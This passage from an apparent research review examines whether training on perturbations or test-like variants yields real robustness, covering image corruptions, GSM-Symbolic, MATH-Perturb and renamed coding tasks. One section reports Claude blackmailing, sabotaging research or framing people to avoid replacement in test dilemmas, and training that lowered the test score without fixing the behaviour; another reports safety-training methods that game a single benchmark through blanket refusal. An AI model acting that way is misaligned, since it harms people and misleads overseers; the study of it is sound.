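Every augmentation method did worse on the new set, while ordinary training did very slightly better. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the picture, lost almost all of its advantage. AugMix, which blends several differently altered copies, kept more than half. The two methods were only 0.1 points apart on ImageNet-C, so there was no reason to prefer either based on that test. The pattern was the same on the small pictures, where error rose from 17.0% to 23.8% for Patch Gaussian and from 11.1% to 16.0% for AugMix, but only from 27.0% to 27.1% for ordinary training. The figures for ANT and DeepAugment are less exact, because those networks had already been trained with different settings.

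Mintun and colleagues also tested five robust models that do not rely mainly on augmentation. From ImageNet-C to the new set, error rose for two (38.1% to 39.2%, and 52.1% to 52.2%) and fell for three (55.7% to 53.4%, 44.5% to 41.1%, and 44.4% to 41.6%). This is good evidence that the new set is not harder in general, and that the augmented models did worse because their training resembled ImageNet-C more closely.

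The new set is also a short list, and its average hides large differences. The combined method at the bottom of the table cut errors on one type of noise by 31 points but on another corruption, inverse sparkles, by only about two. Without two of the ten corruptions, Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment would have had error rates of 57.2% and 57.3%, practically the same as ordinary training at 57.4%. One of those two is noise that a person would call similar to ImageNet-C's impulse noise, although they are far apart on the similarity measure. So the selection was imperfect, and Patch Gaussian's remaining 1.1-point gain may be partly due to that resemblance.

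### Holding out types of perturbation

Mintun and colleagues recommend setting aside some types of corruption for tuning and others for the final test, as researchers normally do with small datasets. They treat robustness as a second learning problem on top of recognising pictures, in which the alterations used in training are the training examples and the corruptions are the test examples. These datasets are tiny, since ImageNet-C has only 15 corruptions and several augmentation methods combine only about ten basic alterations. The corruptions used for tuning must look different from those used for testing. ImageNet-C comes with extra corruptions for tuning, but they resemble the test corruptions too closely.

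All seven methods in the table still beat ordinary training on ImageNet-C-bar, the best by 9.4 points, so the experiment does not show that robustness is impossible to teach. Methods that use a wide variety of alterations generally kept more of their advantage. Adding many irrelevant alterations to a training mixture also did little harm compared with the benefit of adding a few relevant ones. A developer who expects unknown corruptions therefore has good reason to train on a broad mixture, which is more likely to contain something similar to them.

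More recently, *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (Huang, Du and Snoek, 2026) measured how much of a gain depends on practising the same type of change that the test contains. The researchers trained a small vision-language model to judge whether a caption fits a picture. During training, the model inserted errors into correct captions, for instance by turning a banana into a pear, and then tried to detect and repair them. The errors were of four types: a wrong object, attribute, count or relation. For each of three types, the researchers repeated the training without that type, kept the total amount of practice the same, and tested the model on the missing type using existing benchmarks.

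| Type left out | Before training | Trained without it | Trained with all types | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 86.1 | 87.2 | 88.2 | 52% |
| Attribute | 78.1 | 81.1 | 84.1 | 50% |
| Relation | 76.3 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 48% |

About half of each gain carried over to a type the model had not practised, so a test limited to the practised types would have made the training look about twice as helpful as it was for the new type. The gains are small, and the result for objects rests on a difference of about one point. Over three full training runs, Huang and colleagues saw an average rise of 3.5 points on their main caption benchmarks, but on five broader tests outside caption checking, scores fell slightly on three and rose by less than a point on the other two.

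Held-out perturbation types can also end up in the training data by accident. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that large image models now train on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, many of them blurred, noisy or badly compressed, so these models have already trained on the kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C. Their high scores on that test might reflect either robustness or familiarity, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two.

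The researchers responded by inventing six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. One replaces each tile of a picture with a different small picture of a similar colour, and another rebuilds the picture from bent vertical lines. They applied these at five intensities to 273 pictures in each of 16 classes, about 131,000 images in all, and tested 58 vision models. Scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off, but scores on the new set varied widely. The new set was also further from web images than ImageNet-C was, at about 70 against 40 on a standard measure of the distance between image collections.

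This evidence is weaker than Mintun's in one respect, because the researchers did not match the two sets for difficulty. They set the top intensity so high that either people or a reference model could only guess, so a low score may reflect the difficulty of the images as much as their unfamiliarity. The new distortions are also unlike most conditions in which models are used. Someone choosing a model for a traffic camera would learn more from testing it on fog than on these distortions, even if its training data included plenty of fog.

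### Language models that train on variants

Language models show a similar pattern. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment with Olmo 3, an open model, on three tests: MuSR (reasoning about short stories), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and MBPP (short Python tasks). The researchers trained the model on altered copies of some test items (paraphrased, reshuffled or with details substituted), then compared its scores on those items with its scores on other items from the same test.

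Where training on copies raised scores, it raised them almost equally on both groups, with a gap of at most three percentage points except after training on exact copies of MBPP (15 points) and ZebraLogic (5 points). The model had therefore learned the type of question, not just the answers. But for MuSR and ZebraLogic, its score on a second test from a similar field did not change significantly. Training on altered copies of MBPP did raise the score on HumanEval, but both tests consist of short Python exercises, so the gain may only reflect their similarity.

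Checking for contamination by writing new questions in the style of the old ones would therefore miss a model trained on variants. The model would do well on the new questions even though what it had learned was narrow. *Benchmark Shadows* (2026) calls such narrow gains "benchmark shadows" and notes that they can arise without any leaked questions.

Work on code models has come closer to Mintun's experiment, though it only partly tests unseen types of change. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) trained six small and mid-sized models on programming instructions altered in nine ways, at three levels. Character changes included typing errors and altered capitals, word changes included synonyms, and sentence changes included translating the text into another language and back. The models then had to solve HumanEval tasks with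 similarly altered descriptions.

The original models solved 6.2% of the altered tasks on average. They solved 26.8% after training on altered instructions and 26.3% after training on the same instructions without alterations, so almost all of the improvement came from ordinary extra training.

Liu and colleagues emphasise a different measure, relative degradation, the share of a model's score on clean tasks that it loses on altered ones. Training on altered instructions brought this down to 8.2%, compared with 12.8% for training on clean instructions. However, relative degradation also improves when a model gets worse at clean tasks. This happened with StarCoderBase-1B, the smallest model, whose detailed results are given as the percentage of tasks solved.

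| Training instructions | Clean tasks | Character changes | Word changes | Sentence changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Clean | 21.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| Character changes | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Word changes | 17.1 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| Sentence changes | 20.7 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 |
| All three levels | 20.2 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 19.2 |

When the test used word changes, the model trained on word changes lost only 3.5% of its clean score, while the model trained on clean instructions lost 13.6%. The first model was much more robust by that measure, but it solved fewer of the altered tasks, 16.5% compared with 18.4%.

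The study mostly tested each model on the level of change that it had trained on. This table is the main exception, and it shows little reliable transfer between levels. Training on character changes gave a worse result on word changes than clean training did (15.2% against 18.4% of tasks solved), while training on sentence changes helped slightly on character changes (15.2% against 14.3%). Transfer was better between similar changes. Models trained on typing errors or swapped letters solved 16.0% and 16.3% of tasks with altered capitals. Clean training gave 14.8% on those tasks, and training on altered capitals gave 16.3%. With one small model and 161 tasks, differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The researchers list the limited range of alterations as a weakness and warn that unseen ones might give different results.

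### Training with the test's own generator

A developer can go further and train on output from the program that makes the test. Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026), in *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried this with GeneBench, their tool for making existing programming tests harder. Its 22 operations complicate a program without changing what it does, for example by adding parallel threads or calls to outside libraries. A search procedure combines them at random and keeps results that are complex but still readable, so each run yields different programs.

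Thirteen models lost 35.2% of their performance on average when they moved from the original tests to GeneBench's versions. Models that had trained on examples from other runs of the tool still lost 17% on average, with individual losses between 4.7% and 30.3%. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool is hard to overfit. But although the two averages may be only roughly comparable, training on the tool's output seems to have removed a good part of the loss, which could instead mean that the models overfit to the tool. To learn whether they had become better at complex code, an evaluator would have to test them on complex code from another source.

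Puzzles allow a cleaner comparison because a program can generate unlimited examples of one type for training, and researchers can then test the model on another type. *PuzzleCraft* (2025) reports that vision-language models trained on a single type of visual puzzle, such as jigsaws or rotated pictures, improved at that type but not at others, where they sometimes fell below their starting level. Training on a mixture improved performance on every puzzle type in the mixture, which again leaves open whether the models would improve on a type outside it.

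In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), a model trained only on Knights and Knaves puzzles, which involve working out who is lying and who is telling the truth, scored 99.1% on them. Puzzle training often helped with mathematics too, but one model's score on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, dropped from 24.35 to 2.47. A near-perfect score on an endless supply of new puzzles of one type therefore did not guarantee competence even at another short, rule-bound game.

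### Training on scenarios like the safety test

A known family of perturbations misleads most when the test stands for a danger that nobody can list in full. Anthropic's researchers ran into this with tests that put Claude in fictional dilemmas, where it had a goal, such as avoiding replacement, and could pursue it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the obvious first remedy, which was to train the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well.

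| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test eventually improved results on the test, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which probe a model in a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because the test then loses its value as a warning while the underlying problem remains. They report a comparable result in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas. It almost never attempted blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved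 far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

The advice data, in which the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, did as well on the test with far fewer examples and gave the best overall result on an older version of the audit. These data look quite different from the test, but that is not the only possible explanation for their success. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave, and without this step misbehaviour stayed at 19%, so the content of the answers evidently mattered a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train on the test's own type of case when the fault is narrow, such as weakness to one particular trick. This is the harmless case again, in which the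 family covers everything the developer needs to fix.

Overfitting of this sort can happen even when nobody trains on cases like the test. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents proposed ways to train a model out of a fault, saw the resulting score, and tried again. They knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test items. The researchers report the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves,

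(new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

so a model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap.

One team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model wrongly obeys instructions hidden in a document it is reading. When the team's only feedback came from a single benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark, and on a third it made the model worse (−11.9%). The researchers repeated the exercise with three benchmarks for refusing harmful requests. The typical agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on its own team's benchmark, but the winning methods had almost no average effect on the benchmarks their team had not used. This is partly because a single benchmark of this kind rewards refusing everything. On HarmBench, methods that failed a separate check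 for excessive refusals had closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed.

Scoring the agents on three to five benchmarks at once worked much better. For jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), the benchmarks disguised harmful requests by adding a strange string of characters at the end, framing them as role-play, or rewording them. The overall score was a geometric mean, which is zero if a method fails to improve on even one benchmark. With this scoring, the top methods for all ten faults beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. For almost every fault, the method chosen for further testing also improved the model's behaviour in open-ended conversations with an automated auditor.

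Even so, beyond some point, higher scores on the known benchmarks no longer led to better audits. For deception, a method ranked mid-leaderboard did as well in the audit as the top-ranked one. The comparison covered only four methods for each of two faults, too few to show where the benefit ends.

### How far broad training carries

Several results count against the stronger claim that training on a known family teaches only that family. In *EvolveScaler* (2026), the researchers built a generator of texts in which the facts keep changing and continued training one of their models on 200, 2,000 and then 6,000 of its examples. The average score on eight independently built benchmarks rose at each step, although the training data contained none of their questions. With the same number of examples, a mixture of text lengths beat any single length on all eight benchmarks. Keeping track of changing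 facts, unlike solving jigsaws, is perhaps part of many other tasks.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports a gain on a test even further from the training material. A model with 7 billion parameters received its later training only on logic puzzles, with no mathematics problems. On OlymMATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics questions, the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16.0% to 36.0%. A model can raise this score by trying a wider variety of approaches, without becoming more likely to succeed the first time, but a purely narrow skill would not have produced this gain. Kutasov and colleagues likewise cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's constitution and stories of well-behaved AI systems, none of which resembled the test.

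These successes make it unreasonable to dismiss a model just because its developer trained on perturbations. They also strengthen the case for testing models on tasks outside the training family. Puzzle training helped one model with hard mathematics but left another almost unable to play Countdown, and scores on the practised puzzles would not have predicted either outcome.

Training on more perturbations makes broader robustness more likely, but it can leave none for testing that robustness. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that training on more wordings of the instructions around a question raised both the average score and the score on the worst wording, with smaller gains each time. Picking a few good wordings in advance proved difficult. The best single wording for one model was also the best for another on only about 30% of the datasets, and choosing at random gave the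 most stable results. This favours training on as many wordings as possible. In the largest condition, though, the models had trained on every available wording, an average of 6.3 per dataset, which left none for checking whether they were robust to new ones.

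## Whether a lower score on variants shows memorisation

When a model scores lower on altered questions than on the originals, researchers often conclude that it memorised the originals. The view that random variation exposes memorisation rests largely on these drops, so other possible causes matter. The most disputed example is GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues' template-based mathematics test. Two groups have re-examined its statistics, and others have repeated its most striking experiment on newer models.

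### What GSM-Symbolic found

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models available in 2024. They treated the 5,000 variants as 50 tests of 100 questions each, which gave every model 50 scores to compare with its score on the 100 originals. By their count, the original score lay towards the top of the range of variant scores for 21 of the 25 models. Changing only the names in a question had little effect on the average score, while changing the numbers lowered it more.

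They made two other kinds of variant. One added one or two clauses that change the calculation, such as a discount on large bills. The other added a clause that sounds relevant but changes nothing. In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

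| Model | Originals | Variants | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 10.8 | 15.9 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-trained) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the models' training data, which would explain the fall from the first column to the second. They also hypothesised that the models imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reason logically. This second claim is much broader and rests mainly on the results for questions with irrelevant clauses.

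A fall like these has at least four possible causes, and each calls for a different check.

| Cause | How it lowers the score on variants | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The model recalls an answer or method that no longer fits | Alter questions that the model cannot have trained on in the same way, and see whether the fall disappears |
| Harder variants | The change adds steps, larger numbers or less helpful names | Measure fidelity on an uncontaminated model, or match the difficulty and compare again |
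| Ambiguity | The altered question has more than one reasonable answer | Ask people to solve the variants without seeing the answer key |
| Noise | The model was lucky on the originals or unlucky on the variants | Repeat the unaltered test, and calculate the error from the number of templates |

### Noise: 5,000 questions from 100 templates

Mirzadeh and colleagues were surprised that a model's score varied so much among the 50 sets, since only names and numbers changed. An earlier re-analysis, ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argues that this variation is expected of a solver that sometimes makes mistakes. A model that gets each question right with probability 0.82 has a standard deviation of 3.8 points on sets of 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini, which averaged 82.1% on the variants, had a standard deviation of 3.4. The variation also grew as Mirzadeh and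 colleagues added clauses, which they took as a sign that pattern-matching was getting harder. But the variance of a score is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer, so it rises as a model's accuracy falls towards 50%.

The more important question is whether the fall in the average is real. The 5,000 answers are not independent evidence, because a template about fractions of a journey, for example, may be hard for a model whichever numbers it contains. In a later reproduction, Gemma 2 27B got either all or none of the versions right for 56 of the 100 templates.

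A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model's results on any two variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.5. Statisticians then divide the number of answers by

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.5 = 25.5,

where 50 is the number of variants per template. The 5,000 answers carry as much information as 5,000 / 25.5 ≈ 196 independent ones. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 196), or 2.9 percentage points. Treating all 5,000 answers as independent gives 0.6 points, which makes the result look five times as precise as it is.

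The evaluator wants the difference between variants and originals, and there is only one original per template. If the original has the same correlation with its variants, the difficulty they share cancels out of the difference, and the standard error of the fall is

√(0.8 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 + 1/50) / 100) ≈ 2.9 points.

(The two figures agree only because 0.5 was chosen.) The standard error is 2.8 points, so a fall must exceed about 5.6 points to be significant at the 5% level. Generating 1,000 variants per template instead of 50 would leave the standard error at 2.8 points, but writing 400 templates instead of 100 would halve it.

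Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models, all with public weights, and analysed the results with a method that allows for this. Their mixed model describes the chance of a right answer by its log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

log-odds = a + uₜ + b × v.

Here v is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, a is the model's general level, and uₜ is the difficulty of template t. The method assumes that the templates' difficulties follow a bell curve and estimates its width. The main quantity is b, the effect of being a variant after allowing for the template. Researchers usually report it as an odds ratio, e^b, which is 1 if variants make no difference. For Microsoft's Phi-2 the odds ratio was 0.23. On a template where Phi-2 had an 80% chance of solving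 the original (odds of 4 to 1), its odds on a variant would be 0.92 to 1, a 48% chance.

To judge how much of each result could be due to chance, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and refitted the equation, doing this 2,000 times for each model. They redrew whole templates rather than single questions, so the 50 variants of a template always stayed together.

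Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. With 20 tests at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance, and after correction for this only Phi-2's change remained significant. Its score fell from 60.0% to 39.7%.

The other falls may still be real. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average fall across all 20 was 5.3 points. A test on 100 templates will often miss an effect of that size in a single model. However, the 19 falls are not independent evidence, because every model faced the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easy, all the models' scores would have fallen together.

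An analysis in ICLR Blogposts, which used only the published averages, reached a similar conclusion. It found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models when each was tested separately. It then took one model from each of seven families, to avoid counting close relatives twice, and found weak evidence of a general fall in scores. The two-sided p-value was 0.047 using the largest model from each family and 0.078 using the smallest.

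They also found that one model, the base version of Llama 3 8B, scored significantly higher on the variants (74.6%) than on the originals (61.0%). This is probably a mistake in the published table, which gives identical variant scores for the base and instruction-trained versions. Długosz and colleagues measured 47.4% for the base version and 69.9% for the instruction-trained one, and the base version did worse on variants than on originals.

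Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They accept that their result is not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a question should get it right whatever names it uses, so a model that solves the original should solve the renamed version every time. Gemma 2 9B did not. This is a fair test of reliability, but a model that makes careless mistakes would fail it too, even if it had not memorised the test. Such a model would sometimes miss the original and solve the renamed version, as well as the reverse, whereas memorisation would make a model succeed more often on the originals. Only the average fall in score can show that difference, so the statistical criticism still applies.

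### Harder variants: larger numbers and extra steps

Mirzadeh and colleagues illustrate their templates with one based on a question about a child's toys. The original question has 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls. The template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so it cannot reproduce the original question.

Larger numbers make arithmetic errors more likely. An ICLR Blogposts analysis measured how often two models added numbers of various lengths correctly, then predicted how often they would get all three of the toy question's sums right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the prediction was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges close to the original, a difference of 4.5 points. The model's overall fall on GSM-Symbolic was 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the predicted difference was only 0.8 points. These predictions cover one template, which may not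 be typical.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that the range of numbers did not increase much in the variants, and that models such as Gemma 2 9B calculate almost perfectly within it. In that model's written solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a typical question takes four calculations, the chance of getting them all right drops from 95.7% to 93.4%. That would account for a little over two points of the model's fall of nearly eight.

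Długosz and colleagues checked all 100 templates and found that the numbers in the variants were larger overall. They then gave each question a score for its numbers, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in it. The bakery problem from the start of this report, with 40, 5, 7 and 4, scores 1.60 + 0.70 + 0.85 + 0.60 = 3.75. Its variant with 55, 6, 9 and 3 scores 3.95, and changing the 55 loaves to 550 would add exactly 1. The researchers added this score to their equation, so that b now measured the effect of being a variant among questions with similar numbers.

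The fall was no longer significant for four of the eight models where it had been. The table gives their odds ratios, where 1 would mean that variants were no harder.

| Model | Before allowing for number size | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 7B (instruction-trained) | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.59 |

Długosz and colleagues conclude that number size accounts for the significance in these cases. This is true, but on the log-odds scale number size explains only about half of the effect for Phi-3.5-mini and about a fifth for the two Gemma models. The rest may be memory, noise or some other difference. Gemma 2B's odds ratio barely changed, and it lost significance mainly because the original result was close to the threshold (its p-value went from 0.030 to 0.081).

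They also had the eight models write a short Python program for each question, so that a computer did the arithmetic. The falls in score from originals to variants almost disappeared. Phi-2 solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants. Its score had hardly changed on the originals but had risen by 27 points on the variants. It could evidently work out the method for the variants and had trouble with the arithmetic.

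Even this doesn't rule out memorisation. Phi-2's fall in score remained significant after the adjustment for number size, and one reason could be that it had memorised the sums in the original questions. Its weak arithmetic would then have shown only on the variants, and a calculator would remove the difference whether or not it had memorised the sums.

The same difficulty arises on a larger scale in university mathematics. In *ASyMOB*, Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025) produced 35,368 problems from 100 originals, such as integrals and limits, by adding symbols, replacing those symbols with random numbers, or inserting expressions that equal 1, such as sin²x + cos²x. For example, the integral of x²eˣ can become the integral of x²e^(Fx), which needs one extra substitution but otherwise the same technique. Models solved 74.6% of the originals on average and 46.8% of the full set.

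The 28-point fall is weak evidence of memorisation. In 45% of the problems, the researchers had replaced every added symbol with a complicated expression equal to 1, so the average mostly reflects how they mixed their variants. They confirmed that the models could simplify each expression when it appeared alone, but a problem containing several of them still takes longer and gives more chances for error. Mathematica, WolframAlpha and SymPy, which do algebra by fixed procedures and have no test questions to remember, also failed on some variants that some language models could solve.

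One of the changes is more informative than the others. The researchers replaced every added symbol with the number 1, which put redundant 1s in the text but left the problem mathematically identical to the original, and scores still fell. The calculations were not meaningfully harder, so the models were sensitive to how the problem was written. That could be because they had seen the original, or because they had seen few problems written with redundant 1s.

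The strongest models' scores fell much less than the others'. Letting models run code helped the weaker ones but made no difference to the most advanced, which suggests that the weaker models' losses, like Phi-2's, were partly due to calculation errors.

### Ambiguity: the irrelevant clauses

An ICLR Blogposts analysis found that irrelevant clauses caused statistically significant drops in score for every model, so noise can't explain them. Larger numbers don't explain them either, because each clause adds only one fact to a question that GPT-4o otherwise solves 95% of the time.

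Mirzadeh and colleagues showed the models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause, then asked the version that included it. This help made no real difference for most models, which they see as evidence of a deep fault in reasoning. But the ICLR Blogposts analysts point out that the result fits poorly with the idea that models merely imitate, because a good imitator would have copied the method from the eight solutions.

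Alternatively, the models may have treated the extra fact as relevant. In one published example, the task is to find how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The answer key leaves out the donation and gives $60. Both o1 models subtracted the donated items and answered $39. A person might well do the same, since the question makes the donation a condition. In the kiwi question, by contrast, the small kiwis still count as kiwis, so there is little reason to subtract them.

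Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release these questions, so a 2026 replication needed new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, and 945 were usable. On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost accuracy much as the 2024 models had.

GPT-5.5 then audited the clauses and judged only 117 of the 945 (12.4%) to be irrelevant. One clause it judged irrelevant mentioned a bulk discount for buying 50 or more of an item, in a question about a smaller purchase. One it rejected stated that officials had later reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point shots as two-pointers, which plausibly changes the points total. On the 117 questions, the three models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and no fall was significant.

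This is good evidence that much of the original fall came from ambiguous questions. It applies to GPT-4o as well as to the newer models, so progress since 2024 can't be the whole explanation. But the evidence is weaker because a language model decided which clauses were ambiguous. If models share a tendency to treat irrelevant facts as meaningful, that model would tend to call a clause ambiguous when it misleads the models under test. The audit would then remove evidence of this fault along with the unfair questions.

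The auditors also agreed poorly. Opus, checking its own clauses, accepted 36% as irrelevant, three times as many as GPT-5.5. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The falls in score were indistinguishable from zero under both auditors, which is reassuring, but a panel of people solving the questions without the answer key would be a better check.

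### Memory: changes that defeat a memorised method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models apply a memorised method to problems where it no longer works. Twelve doctoral students made two altered versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of American school competition questions. The simple version could still be solved by the original method, while the hard version changed as few words as possible but made that method fail. Both versions had a different answer from the original.

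In one problem, ten people sit around a table, three of them are chosen at random, and the task is to find the chance that the three sat in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and ten sets of three consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three are chosen in order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second person must sit in the middle, in any of ten seats, and the other two can sit on either side of them in two ways, so the answer is 20/720 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In some of its wrong answers, it took the condition to mean only that the three sat in neighbouring seats, and gave 1/12.

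| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

All 18 models did much worse on the hard changes. This alone does not show memorisation, because the new problems needed more advanced methods, and Huang and colleagues call them more difficult. The wrong answers are better evidence. A model that follows a memorised method will tend to give the answer to the original problem, whereas one that finds the new problem too hard could give almost any wrong answer. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each of two models and attributed eight of o1-mini's and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods. These counts give only rough estimates, but they suggest that most of the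 drop in scores came from ordinary difficulty and a substantial part from memorisation.

The simple changes allow a cleaner comparison. MATH has a training set and a test set, and Huang and colleagues drew problems from both. Developers freely train on the training set, so models are more likely to have memorised it. If the altered problems were just harder, scores should fall on both sets.

| Model | Training part, original | Training part, altered | Test part, original | Test part, altered |
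|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath 13B | 32.3 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 26.1 |
| NuminaMath 7B | 51.2 | 44.5 | 33.0 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o | 68.9 | 61.0 | 64.4 | 63.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8 | 57.3 | 67.0 | 60.0 |
| o1-mini | 93.9 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 97.4 |

MetaMath, a small model specialised for mathematics, solved 53 of the 164 original training problems but only 12 of the altered ones. On the test part, it solved 6 of the 115 originals and 9 of the altered problems. Its drop on the training problems is almost certainly due to memorisation, since the same kind of alteration did not lower its score on the test problems, which it was less likely to have trained on. Llama and NuminaMath show the same pattern to a lesser degree. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost points on both parts, which could mean either that the altered problems are harder or that it had seen the originals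 from both parts. With only 115 test problems, its seven-point loss there could also be due to chance.

### Memory: familiar code under unfamiliar names

Coding tasks can be compared in the same way, using their date. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) first looked for direct signs of memorisation in SWE-bench Verified. They gave a model a task's identification number and a small part of the problem description, then revealed more in each round, while experts checked whether the model produced details it had not yet been given. Every model did so on more than 65% of the tasks, and produced parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%. The larger figure includes cases where a model only named the right file, which it might sometimes have guessed from knowing the project.

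They then built a system that changes how a project looks each time an agent enters it. It can reword the problem, rename the project's files, classes and functions, reorder definitions within a file, and rewrite the code near the fault in a different style. The random seed determines the changes. For example, if the system renames Django's `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite`, the agent sees only the new name, and a translator converts the agent's commands back to the real names before they run. The researchers ran the project's tests to confirm that reordered and rewritten code still worked and still contained the fault.

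| Model | Original tasks solved | Reworded problem only | New names only | All four changes | Increase in actions, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 116% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | – | 42.3% | 81% |

Renaming caused most of the fall in scores, and rewording the problem made almost no difference. Gemini's larger fall can't be compared with the others because the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. These falls are much larger than those from Mahmud and colleagues' random rewritings, which kept every file, class and function name.

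The renamed project could be harder for every agent, because a class that handles database queries under the name `LedgerSuite` would slow down even an agent that had never seen Django. To test this, the researchers applied all four changes to 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.3% of them both with and without the changes, whereas on the older tasks it had lost nearly a quarter of its successes. A similar loss here would have been only four or five of the 19 tasks it solved, so chance could have hidden it.

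The number of actions gives a stronger contrast because every task contributes to it, solved or not. The changes made GPT-5.4-mini take 76% more actions on the old tasks but only 8% more on the new ones. If the disguise itself made projects much harder to explore, the model should have needed many more actions on the new tasks too. The researchers ran this control on only one model, and on tasks it mostly failed anyway. This is still the best evidence in this group that lower scores on variants came mainly from familiarity with the original tasks.

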